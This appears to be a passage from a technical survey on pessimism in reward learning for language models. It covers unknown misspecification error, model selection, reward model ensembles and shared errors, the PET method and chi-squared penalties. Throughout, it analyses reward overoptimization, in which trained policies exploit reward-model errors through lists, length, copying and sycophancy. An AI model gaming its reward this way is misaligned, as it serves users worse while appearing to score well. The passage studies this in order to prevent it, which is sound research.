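Raising the threshold, penalizing distance from the reference and filtering for disagreement all take $\varepsilon$ as an input. The developer can get a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from data, but an upper bound also requires knowing how the true reward behaves on responses that are not in the data.

### What held-out comparisons measure

The usual check on a reward model is its average log-loss on comparisons kept out of training. For a reward $r$, the expected loss is

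$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\,H(P^*)}_{\text{randomness of the labels}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_r)}_{\text{misfit}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the true label probabilities. A loss of 0.69 nats could come from a perfect model of nearly tied pairs, or from a useless model that predicts 50% for every pair. The randomness cancels when a developer subtracts one model's loss from another's, so held-out loss can rank reward models. Measuring the misfit itself requires an estimate of the true win rates, for example from several labels per pair.

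Suppose a developer collects such labels and finds that the best-fitting reward in the class has an average misfit of 0.0008 nats. If Bradley–Terry holds, the uniform approximator's misfit is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, and the best-fitting reward's misfit is no larger, so $\varepsilon\ge\sqrt{2\times0.0008}=0.04$. The misfit gives no upper bound on $\varepsilon$, because a misfit of zero is compatible with any $\varepsilon$.

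The earlier example with linear functions of length illustrates this. Suppose every comparison in the training and held-out sets is between the brief answer and the fuller one.

| Answer | Words | Reward, first truth | Reward, second truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fuller | 200 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Rambling | 1,100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Under both truths the fuller answer wins 51% of comparisons, so the data have the same distribution. The line that rises by 0.04 per hundred words fits them perfectly. This line is the true reward under the first truth, so $\varepsilon=0$. Under the second, $\varepsilon=0.04$ and the line overrates the rambling answer by 0.80.

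No learner can do well under both truths. A learner that always gives the rambling answer loses 0.44 under the second truth, and one that always gives the fuller answer loses 0.36 under the first. The best compromise is to give the rambling answer 45% of the time, which loses about 0.20 under either truth, no matter how many comparisons the learner has.

### Letting the data choose the reward class

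A developer might try to avoid having to know the size of the approximation error by training with several reward classes, from small to large, and using the data to choose between them. Cross-validation does this well in supervised learning, where it balances approximation error against statistical complexity. Lee and colleagues study the same approach for offline policy learning, where poor data coverage is a third source of error.

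They consider $M$ linear classes that are nested, meaning that each class keeps the features of the one before it and adds more. The learner has one fixed dataset of $n$ numerical ratings. For each class $k$, their single-class regret bound gives a guarantee, and the learner would like to match the best of these guarantees without knowing which class provides it:

$$\min_k\Big\{\epsilon_k(\pi,\hat\pi)+\sqrt{\tfrac{d_k}{n}}\ \mathbb E_\pi\sqrt{\phi_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}\phi_k}\Big\}.$$

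These are the approximation, complexity and coverage terms of that bound, where $d_k$ is the number of features in class $k$. Their Theorem 2 rules this out. For any factor $\alpha$, there are nested classes and a sample size of order $\alpha^2$ or more for which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $\alpha$ times this minimum on some problem.

The proof needs only two actions and two reward classes. One action is common in the data, with $n_1$ ratings, and the other is rare, with $n_2$. The ratings have normal noise with standard deviation 1. The small class allows any reward for the common action but fixes the rare action's reward at 0. The large class allows any reward for each action. With $n_1=1{,}000{,}000$ and $n_2=100$, the two possible problems are as follows.

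| | Common action | Rare action | Better action | Class with a good guarantee | Its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | −0.05 | −0.10 | Common | Large | 0.0014 |
| Second problem | −0.05 | 0 | Rare | Small | 0 |

In the first problem, the large class is correct and the data cover the better action well. In the second, the small class is correct and leaves nothing to estimate about the rare action.

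The two problems differ only in the rare action's mean, by 0.10. The average of its 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.10, so any rule for telling the problems apart is wrong at least 31% of the time in one of them. Each mistake incurs a regret of 0.05, so the expected regret in that problem is at least 0.015, about eleven times the larger of the two guarantees. If only the common action receives more ratings, this ratio grows like $\sqrt{n_1/n_2}$.

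The small class is useful because it replaces missing data on the rare action with an assumption, which only such data could check. So $\varepsilon$ is also unknown in this example, since the small class has a sup-norm error of 0 in one problem and 0.10 in the other.

Offline learning is still possible under the theorem. A learner that always uses the large class keeps the usual guarantee for a correct class, which is weak here only for the rare action. But the learner cannot benefit from a restrictive class whenever that class is right without losing something when it is wrong. The construction relies on specially chosen classes and a very unbalanced dataset, but preference data for language models are likely to be unbalanced in this way, because optimization can favour responses that the reference rarely produces.

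### Dropping one of the three errors

Lee and colleagues also show that a learner can balance any two of the errors if it ignores the third. As noted earlier, the problem is trivial for a learner that ignores complexity. If every class is correct, a learner can compute an LCB for each action under each class and pick the action with the highest LCB overall. Its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best class's guarantee. If some classes are wrong, their approximation errors add up in the bound. In the two-action example, the small class gives the rare action an LCB of exactly 0, higher than the common action's, so this learner picks the rare action in both problems.

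Two methods balance approximation error against complexity, but their guarantees need data that cover every policy. One, SLOPE, estimates each candidate policy's value under every class and puts an interval around each estimate to allow for sampling error. It then uses the smallest class whose interval shares a point with those of all larger classes. For nested classes, its regret is at most 12 times the best available sum of approximation and estimation error.

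The other method is ordinary hold-out, which picks the class whose fitted reward has the smallest squared error on ratings not used for fitting. If $C$ is the largest ratio of any policy's probability of an action to that action's probability in the data, a policy that is greedy for a fitted reward has regret of at most $2\sqrt{C\times\text{mean squared error}}$. With $C=100$, this bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.005. Choosing the class from $n_{\text{out}}$ held-out ratings adds a term of order $\sqrt C/n_{\text{out}}^{1/4}$ to the bound. For the same $C$ and a million held-out ratings, that term is about 0.3, ignoring constants.

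Lee and colleagues tested these methods on synthetic problems with ten actions, averaging over 20 trials. One experiment had 20 states, and every feature map could represent the true reward. The highest-LCB rule nearly matched the best single class. In the other experiment, each action had 100 random features, and the true reward used only the first 30. The classes kept the first 15, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 features, so the two smallest were misspecified. SLOPE and hold-out with an 80/20 split both eventually matched the best class, but hold-out did consistently better with little data.

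Hold-out did better in these experiments than its bound suggests, which is encouraging. But the policy that generated the data chose actions at random regardless of the state, so the data contained every action in every kind of state. Neither experiment combined all three errors, as the impossibility proof does. The experiments also multiplied the theoretical penalties by 0.1, because the full penalties slowed learning too much.

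### Choosing the filter's threshold from data

Disagreement-based regression, which compares two rewards only on responses where they differ by at least $\tau$, can be used without knowing $\varepsilon$. Amortila and colleagues (Proposition A.2) set $\tau$ to each power of two between 1 and a minimum that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For each value, they keep the set of rewards that no other reward beats by more than the sampling error. They then lower $\tau$ from 1 as long as at least one reward belongs to every set so far, and return any such reward.

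Let $\tau^*$ be the smallest value on the grid that is at least $3\varepsilon$. With high probability, the uniform approximator belongs to the sets for $\tau^*$ and every larger value, so the procedure reaches $\tau^*$ or a smaller value. The reward it returns then belongs to the set for $\tau^*$ and has the same guarantee as a learner given $\tau^*$. Rounding up to a power of two can nearly double the threshold, which raises the constant part of the squared-error bound from $17\varepsilon^2$ to at most $50\varepsilon^2$, as long as $3\varepsilon$ is above the grid's minimum.

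In the original example with actions A and B, $f_1$ is off by 0.05 everywhere, and $f_2$ is exact on B but badly wrong on A. With ten million ratings, the sets for $\tau=1$ and $1/2$ contain both rewards, and the sets for $1/4$, $1/8$ and $1/16$ contain only $f_1$. At $1/32$ the filter no longer excludes B, so only $f_2$ remains, and the procedure stops and correctly returns $f_1$.

But the proof shows only that the final threshold is no larger than $\tau^*$, so a pessimistic learner cannot use it to set a penalty. In this example, treating the final threshold of $1/16$ as an estimate of $3\varepsilon$ would give $\varepsilon\approx0.021$, less than half the true value.

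The procedure can also exclude the uniform approximator. In the length example with the second truth, suppose the class contains only the rising line and the uniform approximator, which falls by 0.04 per hundred words. Suppose also that the data are a million ratings of brief and fuller answers. The two lines differ by 0.04 on each of these answers. Once $\tau$ falls to $1/32$, only the rising line is left, and it gives the rambling answer a reward of 0.90 when the true reward is 0.10.

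This does not contradict the proposition, whose guarantee for a new distribution requires bounded probability ratios between that distribution and the data. A learner that relies on the proposition therefore needs data that cover the policy it chooses. Pessimism avoids that requirement only if the uniform approximator stays in the set. Like SLOPE and hold-out, the procedure adapts to unknown error but needs broader coverage. It also assumes a finite class, bounded rewards and ratings, and an $\varepsilon$ below 1/3.

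Guarantees that need coverage of only one policy usually assume the error level is known. Xie and colleagues say this is common among version-space algorithms and suggest that model selection might help in practice. Research on corrupted data, where an adversary alters part of the dataset, has a similar limitation. The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts to unknown coverage but requires the contamination level or a tight upper bound on it. Ye and Yang (2023) also assume a known corruption level and coverage of a single policy in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*.

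### Why online learners can manage without it

An online learner can check its predictions by acting on them. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 when the context, a number between 0 and 1, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm that fits a linear reward model alternates between performing well and performing badly. When its fit is good, it collects data so skewed that the next fit is bad, and the resulting mistakes rebalance the data.

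Their remedy is to test continually for an unexpected fall in average reward and, when one appears, return to an earlier policy that did well. The extra regret from misspecification is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ per round, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is an average error that the learner doesn't need to know. Earlier methods ran several copies of an algorithm with different guesses of $\varepsilon$ and used a master algorithm to pick the copy that earned the most. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), not knowing $\varepsilon$ increases the misspecification term over $T$ rounds by only a factor of $\log T$. Some online guarantees still require a known error level, including that of Hong and colleagues, whose exploration bonus depends on it.

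All the methods that adapt use rewards from the policies they are testing. In the length example, the rambling answer beats the brief one 60% of the time under one truth and 40% under the other, so a learner that could collect about 100 comparisons of the two answers could tell the truths apart with an error rate of about 2.5%. An offline learner has no such comparisons, and running several guesses of $\varepsilon$ in parallel doesn't help when it can't observe which guess earned the most reward.

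Even adaptive sampling may not be enough if the learner has to certify its answer. In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must find every action within a chosen margin of the best one, with a fixed probability of error. They argue that the learner gains nothing from the linear structure if it knows the linear model is wrong but has no bound on how wrong. They also prove that once the allowed model error exceeds a problem-specific limit, the minimum number of samples is the same as with no linear structure. If a bound $L$ on the model error is known and there are $d$ features, widening the confidence radius by $L\sqrt d$ keeps the number of sampling rounds the same as for a correct model.

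The claim about an unknown level is an informal argument, and its setting is not offline. It is still relevant to pessimism because a lower bound on a policy's value is also a certificate. An online learner that minimizes regret can adapt without ever learning $\varepsilon$ because it can act on a wrong model and correct itself later.

### Guessing too low or too high

A developer who has to guess $\varepsilon$ can at least work out how much harm a wrong guess would do. In the example with short, medium and long answers, the true $\varepsilon$ is 1. The table gives FREEHAND's choice for each guess $g$, with unlimited data and an allowance of $g^2/2$ nats per comparison.

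| Guess | 80% of pairs short against medium | Three pairs equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short answer | Long answer |
| 0.3 | No gain over the reference | Long answer |
| 1 | No gain over the reference | No gain over the reference |

A guess of 0.3 does as well as any other in the table under both mixes, although it is less than a third of the true value. The general formula allows for the worst case, so even a developer who knew $\varepsilon$ exactly might do better with a smaller number, but could not tell from the data how much smaller.

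The distance penalty is more forgiving. Suppose the uniform approximator is in the set and the learner subtracts $2g\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi)$ from each policy's worst-case lead. The chosen policy's penalized lead is at least zero, so

$$V(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)-2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ -2(\varepsilon-g)\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi).$$

If $g$ is too low, the learned policy's possible loss against the reference grows only in proportion to the shortfall. If $g$ is too high, the policy is never worse than the reference, and its regret against a comparator is at most $w+2(\varepsilon+g)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{comp}})$. But neither bound applies if a low guess for the threshold removes the uniform approximator from the set, and a high guess widens the set. For a linear class with 100 features, raising the guess from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the minimum width in a typical direction from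 0.5 to 1.0, the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

For the filtered set with $\tau=3g$, a guess $g$ at or above the true error $\varepsilon$ gives a regret bound of $3g+2\varepsilon$ plus sampling error. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 0.25 for a correct guess and 0.40 for a guess twice as large. In the example where the rare action A is better, the learner finds A with unlimited data for any guess between about 0.017 and 0.133. With a lower guess, the filter no longer excludes the common action, and the set loses the uniform approximator. With a higher guess, the filter excludes A too, and the misleading rival stays in the set. The regret is 0.30 in both cases.

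A developer can also calculate how large $\varepsilon$ could be before a policy loses its guaranteed advantage over the reference. Larger guesses for $\varepsilon$ give larger confidence sets, so if the set for the true $\varepsilon$ contains the uniform approximator, so does the set for every larger guess. In that case, a policy with a positive penalized lead at guess $g$ is truly better than the reference whenever $\varepsilon\le g$.

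In the length example with only brief and fuller answers in the data, let the reference always give the brief answer. With unlimited comparisons, the set contains slopes from about $0.04-2g$ to $0.04+2g$ per hundred words. The rambling answer is 1,000 words longer, so its penalized lead is

$$10\,(0.04-2g)-2g=0.40-22g,$$

which is positive for $g$ below about 0.018. The exact limit is 0.02, since among truths that match these data the rambling answer's lead is at least $0.40-20\varepsilon$. The developer then has to judge whether a straight line in length could be wrong by as much as 0.018. Under the second truth it is wrong by 0.04, and no comparison of brief and fuller answers would reveal this.

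## What reward model ensembles show about shared errors

Developers of language models can't list every neural network that fits a preference dataset, so they usually replace the confidence set with an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained on the same comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combine the members' scores for each response by taking the mean or by using one of two pessimistic rules, the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

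### A sample of rewards in place of a set

Each ensemble member fits the data about as well as training allows, so a reasonably large version space would contain it. The minimum over five members therefore roughly approximates the worst case over that space. It is less pessimistic, because the minimum over a few members can't be lower than the minimum over the whole space. But Coste and colleagues take the minimum separately for each response, which adds pessimism, as it does for a lower confidence bound.

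A bigger difference is that the ensemble members vary only by random seed. Coste and colleagues train every member on the same data with the same settings, and the seed sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In a linear class with a unique best fit, every seed would converge to the same reward, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty however few labels it had. In the bandit with a hundred actions observed once each, every member would compute the same averages and pick the same lucky action.

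Variation between seeds shows how much training leaves the reward undetermined on unfamiliar responses. A confidence set also has to reflect how much the fitted reward would change with a fresh set of labels. Training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data would capture some of that variation, but Coste and colleagues train every member on all the data because training on less gives worse reward models.

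An ensemble is therefore not guaranteed to contain the true reward, even if the reward class does. Coste and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, that at least one member does not overestimate the response. Whether this holds depends on how much of the members' error they all share. Suppose 64 responses have equal true rewards, and each member's errors are normal with standard deviation 1. The table gives the median of the largest overestimate among the 64.

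| Share of error variance common to all members | One member | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Half | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The minimum almost eliminates the overestimate if the errors are independent and does nothing if they are all shared.

Coste and colleagues' results are closer to the top row. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, and trained reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters on its labels. In best-of-n sampling, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, even with up to 12,500 responses to choose from and a quarter of the labels flipped. With reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. The reward class was probably misspecified, because the learned models were much smaller than the one that produced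 the labels. The ensembles still helped, so much of the harmful error in that setting must have differed between members.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines five from the same run.

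Eisenstein and colleagues made the members' scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero. The penalty sets the free constant that FREEHAND's reference term cancels.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When one model selected the best of 64 summaries, its choice received an average reward of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from other runs. Models from the same pretraining run thus reveal only about half of the overestimate that models from other runs reveal.

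A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, evaluated the final outputs. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries, as scored by the 3-billion-parameter reward models, beat one from the starting policy.

| Rule | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

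A single reward model averaged 85.3%. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further, and the smallest models failed in that setting even as a pretrain ensemble. When the KL weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the judge's average reward dropped from −0.34 to −0.82 for the policy trained with the ensemble, and from −0.46 to −1.78 for the policy trained with a single small model. The ensemble therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The judge may also have been too lenient, since it learned from the same labels. A separate language model that had not seen those labels found more overoptimization.

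### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. About 8% of the assistant responses in the data were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half the outputs were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful. Policies trained on individual members mostly drifted the same way, so combining the members' scores did not prevent the drift.

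They explain that optimization moves the policy into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate alike, as every reward did in the earlier example where the class could not represent the harm of flattery. They add that analytic uncertainty sets, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, account only for the uncertainty from having a finite number of comparisons and take the pretrained representation as given. A reward that depends on something the representation lacks is outside the class, so this is the misspecification problem in practice.

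Separately built reward models can share errors too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five and found statistically significant sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user, in all of them. The four newer models did much better than the older one, but taking the minimum of the five scores would still overrate agreement wherever all five models do.

Outside reward modelling, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew. One response is to train members to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several output heads to fit the labelled data while disagreeing elsewhere, then uses a little extra supervision to choose between them. This comes closer to exploring a version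 space than changing seeds does, but it still can't produce a function that the network cannot represent.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the limit for the mean rule, which here means finding the best policy under a KL penalty for the average of $n$ bounded reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. By Theorem 3, the policy's true reward converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, to that of the best policy for $\bar r_{\text{train}}$, the average reward over infinitely many training runs. This limit is the best policy available under the penalty if $\bar r_{\text{train}}$ is the true reward, but if $\bar r_{\text{train}}$ is biased, the limit is the policy that optimizes the biased reward.

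When all members are trained on the same dataset, $\bar r_{\text{train}}$ includes that dataset's sampling error as well as the approximation error, and adding members removes neither. Collecting more labels reduces the sampling error, and $\bar r_{\text{train}}$ then approaches the data projection, provided that training finds the best fit. In the length example, the data projection overrates the rambling answer by 0.59, and averaging a thousand models that match it would leave that error at 0.59.

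The theorem is also a poor guide to how many ensemble members a developer needs, because its worst-case constant grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the constant can be about five billion.

Agreement among large ensembles is not evidence that their bias is small. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each member is itself an average of many models, disagreement between members falls to zero as the number of models in each average grows. This happens because the members approach a common limit, and it would happen even if that limit were wrong.

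### Why disagreement misses shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error explicitly. In their simplest model, the error of judge $j$ on a response is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}J,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}J\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

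where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The shared part is absent from the second formula. Take five judges whose shared error has standard deviation 0.3 and whose individual errors have 0.1. Their scores typically differ from the mean by 0.09, while the mean is typically wrong by 0.30. With the two numbers swapped, the scores differ from the mean by 0.27 and the mean is wrong by only 0.17. The panel that agrees more is the less accurate one.

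Their Proposition 4 shows that no better statistic can fix this. If the true quality of some responses rises by any amount and every judge's error on them falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble to identify the shared error. A single outside measure of quality isn't enough, because its noise looks exactly like shared error. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve the problem, but those are hard to find. The two learned measures that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

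Suppose a system picks whichever of $K$ candidates has the highest mean score across several judges. If the error in that mean has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance $v$, the pick's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. Adding judges cannot lower $v$ below the variance of the error they share. In one audit, four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56.

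### Choosing how to combine the scores

If members share errors, a more pessimistic rule might seem the natural remedy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules all come from one formula for the effective reward of a response with member scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

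An imagined adversary shifts weight toward the lowest-scoring members, subject to a penalty that $\beta$ controls. The value $\tilde r$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. The first two terms of its series expansion give the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. This is exact if the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed.

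That approximation can be too pessimistic. With $\beta=0.1$, if four members score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 0, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the mean minus the variance term gives −0.2, lower than any member's score. The variance estimate is also rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

None of these rules corrects a shared error. The exact formula always gives a value between the minimum and the mean, so $\tilde r$ overrates a response by at least 0.3 if every member does. Subtracting the variance can give a value below the minimum, but only where members disagree.

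Pessimistic rules often do no better than the plain mean, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' results with the largest models, the mean did best. This may be because ensemble members disagree by similar amounts on every response. Taking the minimum then lowers every score by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice. The minimum is also noisier than the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.45 for five independent standard normal errors. The minimum helps when members disagree mainly on the responses that are badly overrated.

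Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. About 37% of the questions had a correct candidate. The mean of five judges picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the questions, the minimum on 10.8%, and the best single judge on 7.5%. No rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. The small model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the items, so these comparisons are weak evidence about stronger systems.

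### Fine-tuning a single pessimistic reward

Ensembles wait for random seeds to produce a pessimistic reward. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, called PET, searches for one. It starts from an ordinary fitted reward model and minimizes

$$\max_{\pi}V(\pi;r)+\lambda\,\ell(r)$$

over rewards $r$ in the class, where $V(\pi;r)$ is again a policy's lead over the reference, $\ell(r)$ is the loss on the comparisons and $\lambda$ is a weight. The policies are best-of-n samplers. Among these, the one that ranks its samples by $r$ itself always earns the most reward under $r$, so the inner maximum needs no separate training. At each step the system samples 64 responses, takes the highest-scoring one, and lowers its reward relative to a reference response, while the loss term keeps the reward model faithful to the labels.

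PET resembles FREEHAND with a penalty in place of a threshold, but it optimizes in a different order. FREEHAND picks the policy with the best worst case, while PET picks the reward under which the best policy gains least. Suppose two rewards fit equally well, and one gives response $x$ a lead of 1 and $y$ a lead of 0, while the other does the reverse. FREEHAND mixes the responses equally, which guarantees a lead of 0.5. If the class contains only these two rewards, PET picks one and always gives the response with the higher lead under that reward, but that response's true lead may be 0. PET's proof assumes that the learned reward is also the least favourable one for the policy it produces. This assumption fails in the example, and using a neural network does not guarantee it.

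The proof uses realizability in the same step, when it compares the learned reward's objective with the true reward's. Replacing the true reward with the uniform approximator adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the regret bound, plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the approximator's average loss exceeds the learned reward's. In the theorem, $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt N$, so this last term can grow with more data. The growing $\lambda$ also confines the search to rewards ever closer to the data projection, much as FREEHAND's uninflated threshold does.

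The experiments went well despite these gaps. The policy and the reward model each had about a billion parameters. A larger language model compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones and judged which was better. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL from reference, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
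| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward made the policy far worse than it was at the start, while training on PET's reward made it far better. PET did only slightly better on this measure than the ordinary reward plus a KL penalty, though its summaries won 57.2% of direct comparisons. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3% against 95.0% for the best alternative. A repeat with another seed lowered PET's average to 96.1%.

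This counts against a strong version of the theoretical worry, that a misspecified class would usually make pessimism useless in practice. But PET's reward model had the same architecture as the ordinary one and fitted the comparisons about as well. The class therefore contained a reward that was safe to optimize on this task, and ordinary training had picked a worse one, which is the situation pessimism is designed for. The theoretical failures occur when the data rule out every such reward or the class contains none.

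Misspecification was probably mild on both tasks, at least for the responses that optimization reached. The film-review labels came from the same model that scored the results, and a billion-parameter network can probably represent a model's judgment of sentiment fairly well. For summaries, the evidence is a win rate from one judge, which wouldn't reveal any flaw that the judge shares with the reward model. PET's theorem doesn't explain the main result, because it covers best-of-n policies, which for $n=64$ have a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the policy they sample from. The successful policy had a divergence of 114 from the reference policy.

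### Separating missing data from a wrong class

When all members of an ensemble overrate lists, there are two possible reasons. The class may contain a reward that scores lists correctly, but the data constrain list scores too weakly and every training run extrapolates the same way. A full version space would then include rewards that score lists lower, and pessimism over it would work. Alternatively, there may be no reward in the class that can score lists correctly while also fitting the other comparisons, and then only a larger class or a penalty from outside the class would help. The ensemble experiments cannot distinguish these cases because the members agree in both.

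Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. Increasing the reward models' capacity did not reliably help either.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, came closer to a suitable design. They varied the reward model's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons, and treated a known 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of the size and data used to reach it. But a larger network also extrapolates differently, and more comparisons from the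 same policy add little coverage of the responses that optimization makes more likely.

A cleaner experiment would directly control whether the reward class contains the true reward. The researcher takes frozen features from a language model and defines the true reward as a linear function of, say, 200 of them. One reward class uses all 200 features, so it contains the true reward, and the other omits 20 of them. The Bradley–Terry model generates the labels, so the preference model is correct in both cases. The researcher then fits each class either to comparisons of the reference policy's responses alone or to a dataset that also includes responses from optimized policies.

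| | Reference responses only | Optimized responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the class | Fitted reward may fail; the full version space should protect | Error should shrink toward zero as labels accumulate |
| Truth outside the class | Both may fail | Error should level off above zero |

Because the class is linear, the researcher can use convex optimization to compute a policy's worst-case lead across the whole likelihood set and compare it with the minimum over an ensemble. The ensemble members would have to come from resampled data, because changing seeds would produce no variation here. Each new dataset also changes which responses optimization favours, so the researcher would need to keep sampling until newly trained policies stop producing unfamiliar responses.

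A researcher could run a version of this test with real annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so the researcher could collect human comparisons between list and non-list versions of the same answers, add them to the original data, and retrain reward models of the same size. If the new models score lists correctly on fresh prompts and still fit the original comparisons, the earlier failure came from missing data. Otherwise, the class may be too small, or training may have missed a suitable reward that the network can represent.

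## Pessimism that does not rely on the reward class

The confidence sets in earlier sections contain only members of the reward class, and an ensemble is a sample from that class. If every reward in the class overrates flattery, no such set can make the learner avoid it. A developer can instead use the set of all functions, inside or outside the class, that are close enough to the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. This set contains the true reward whenever the learned reward is accurate enough on those responses.

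### Limiting the average error

Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of the learned reward, and let $s$ be its standard deviation when the reference policy supplies the responses. Write $w=\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio between a policy's probability of a response and the reference's. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

$$\chi^2(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb E_\pi[w]-1.$$

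A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has $\chi^2=99$. The learned reward overvalues a policy's lead over the reference by

$$V(\pi;\hat r)-V(\pi;r^*)=\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,e\big]\ \le\ s\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)}.$$

The equality rewrites the policy's average as a weighted average under the reference. Because $w-1$ averages to zero, subtracting the mean of $e$ leaves the expression unchanged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound. Applying the same inequality without the reference term bounds the error in a policy's average reward by the root-mean-square error times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi)}$.

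So $V(\pi;\hat r)-s\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)}$ is a lower bound on the true lead for all policies at once. It is also the worst case over all rewards whose error has standard deviation at most $s$, since an error proportional to $w-1$ attains it.

This derivation holds whatever the cause of the error. $s$ is mostly noise when there are few labels, and it levels off at the error of the data projection as labels are added. The penalty therefore persists when bias remains, whereas a standard confidence set shrinks around the biased reward.

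In the example where every reward in the class overrates a flattering answer, suppose instead that the reference gives the plain answer 80% of the time and the careful and flattering answers 10% each. The learned rewards for the plain, careful and flattering answers are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and the true rewards are 0, 0.2 and −0.3. The error is 0.6 on the flattering answer and zero elsewhere, so $s=0.18$. The policy that always flatters has a learned lead of 0.25 over the reference and $\chi^2=9$, so its lower bound is 0.25 − 0.18 × 3 = −0.29, which equals its true lead. Because this bound is negative, the learner rejects the policy.

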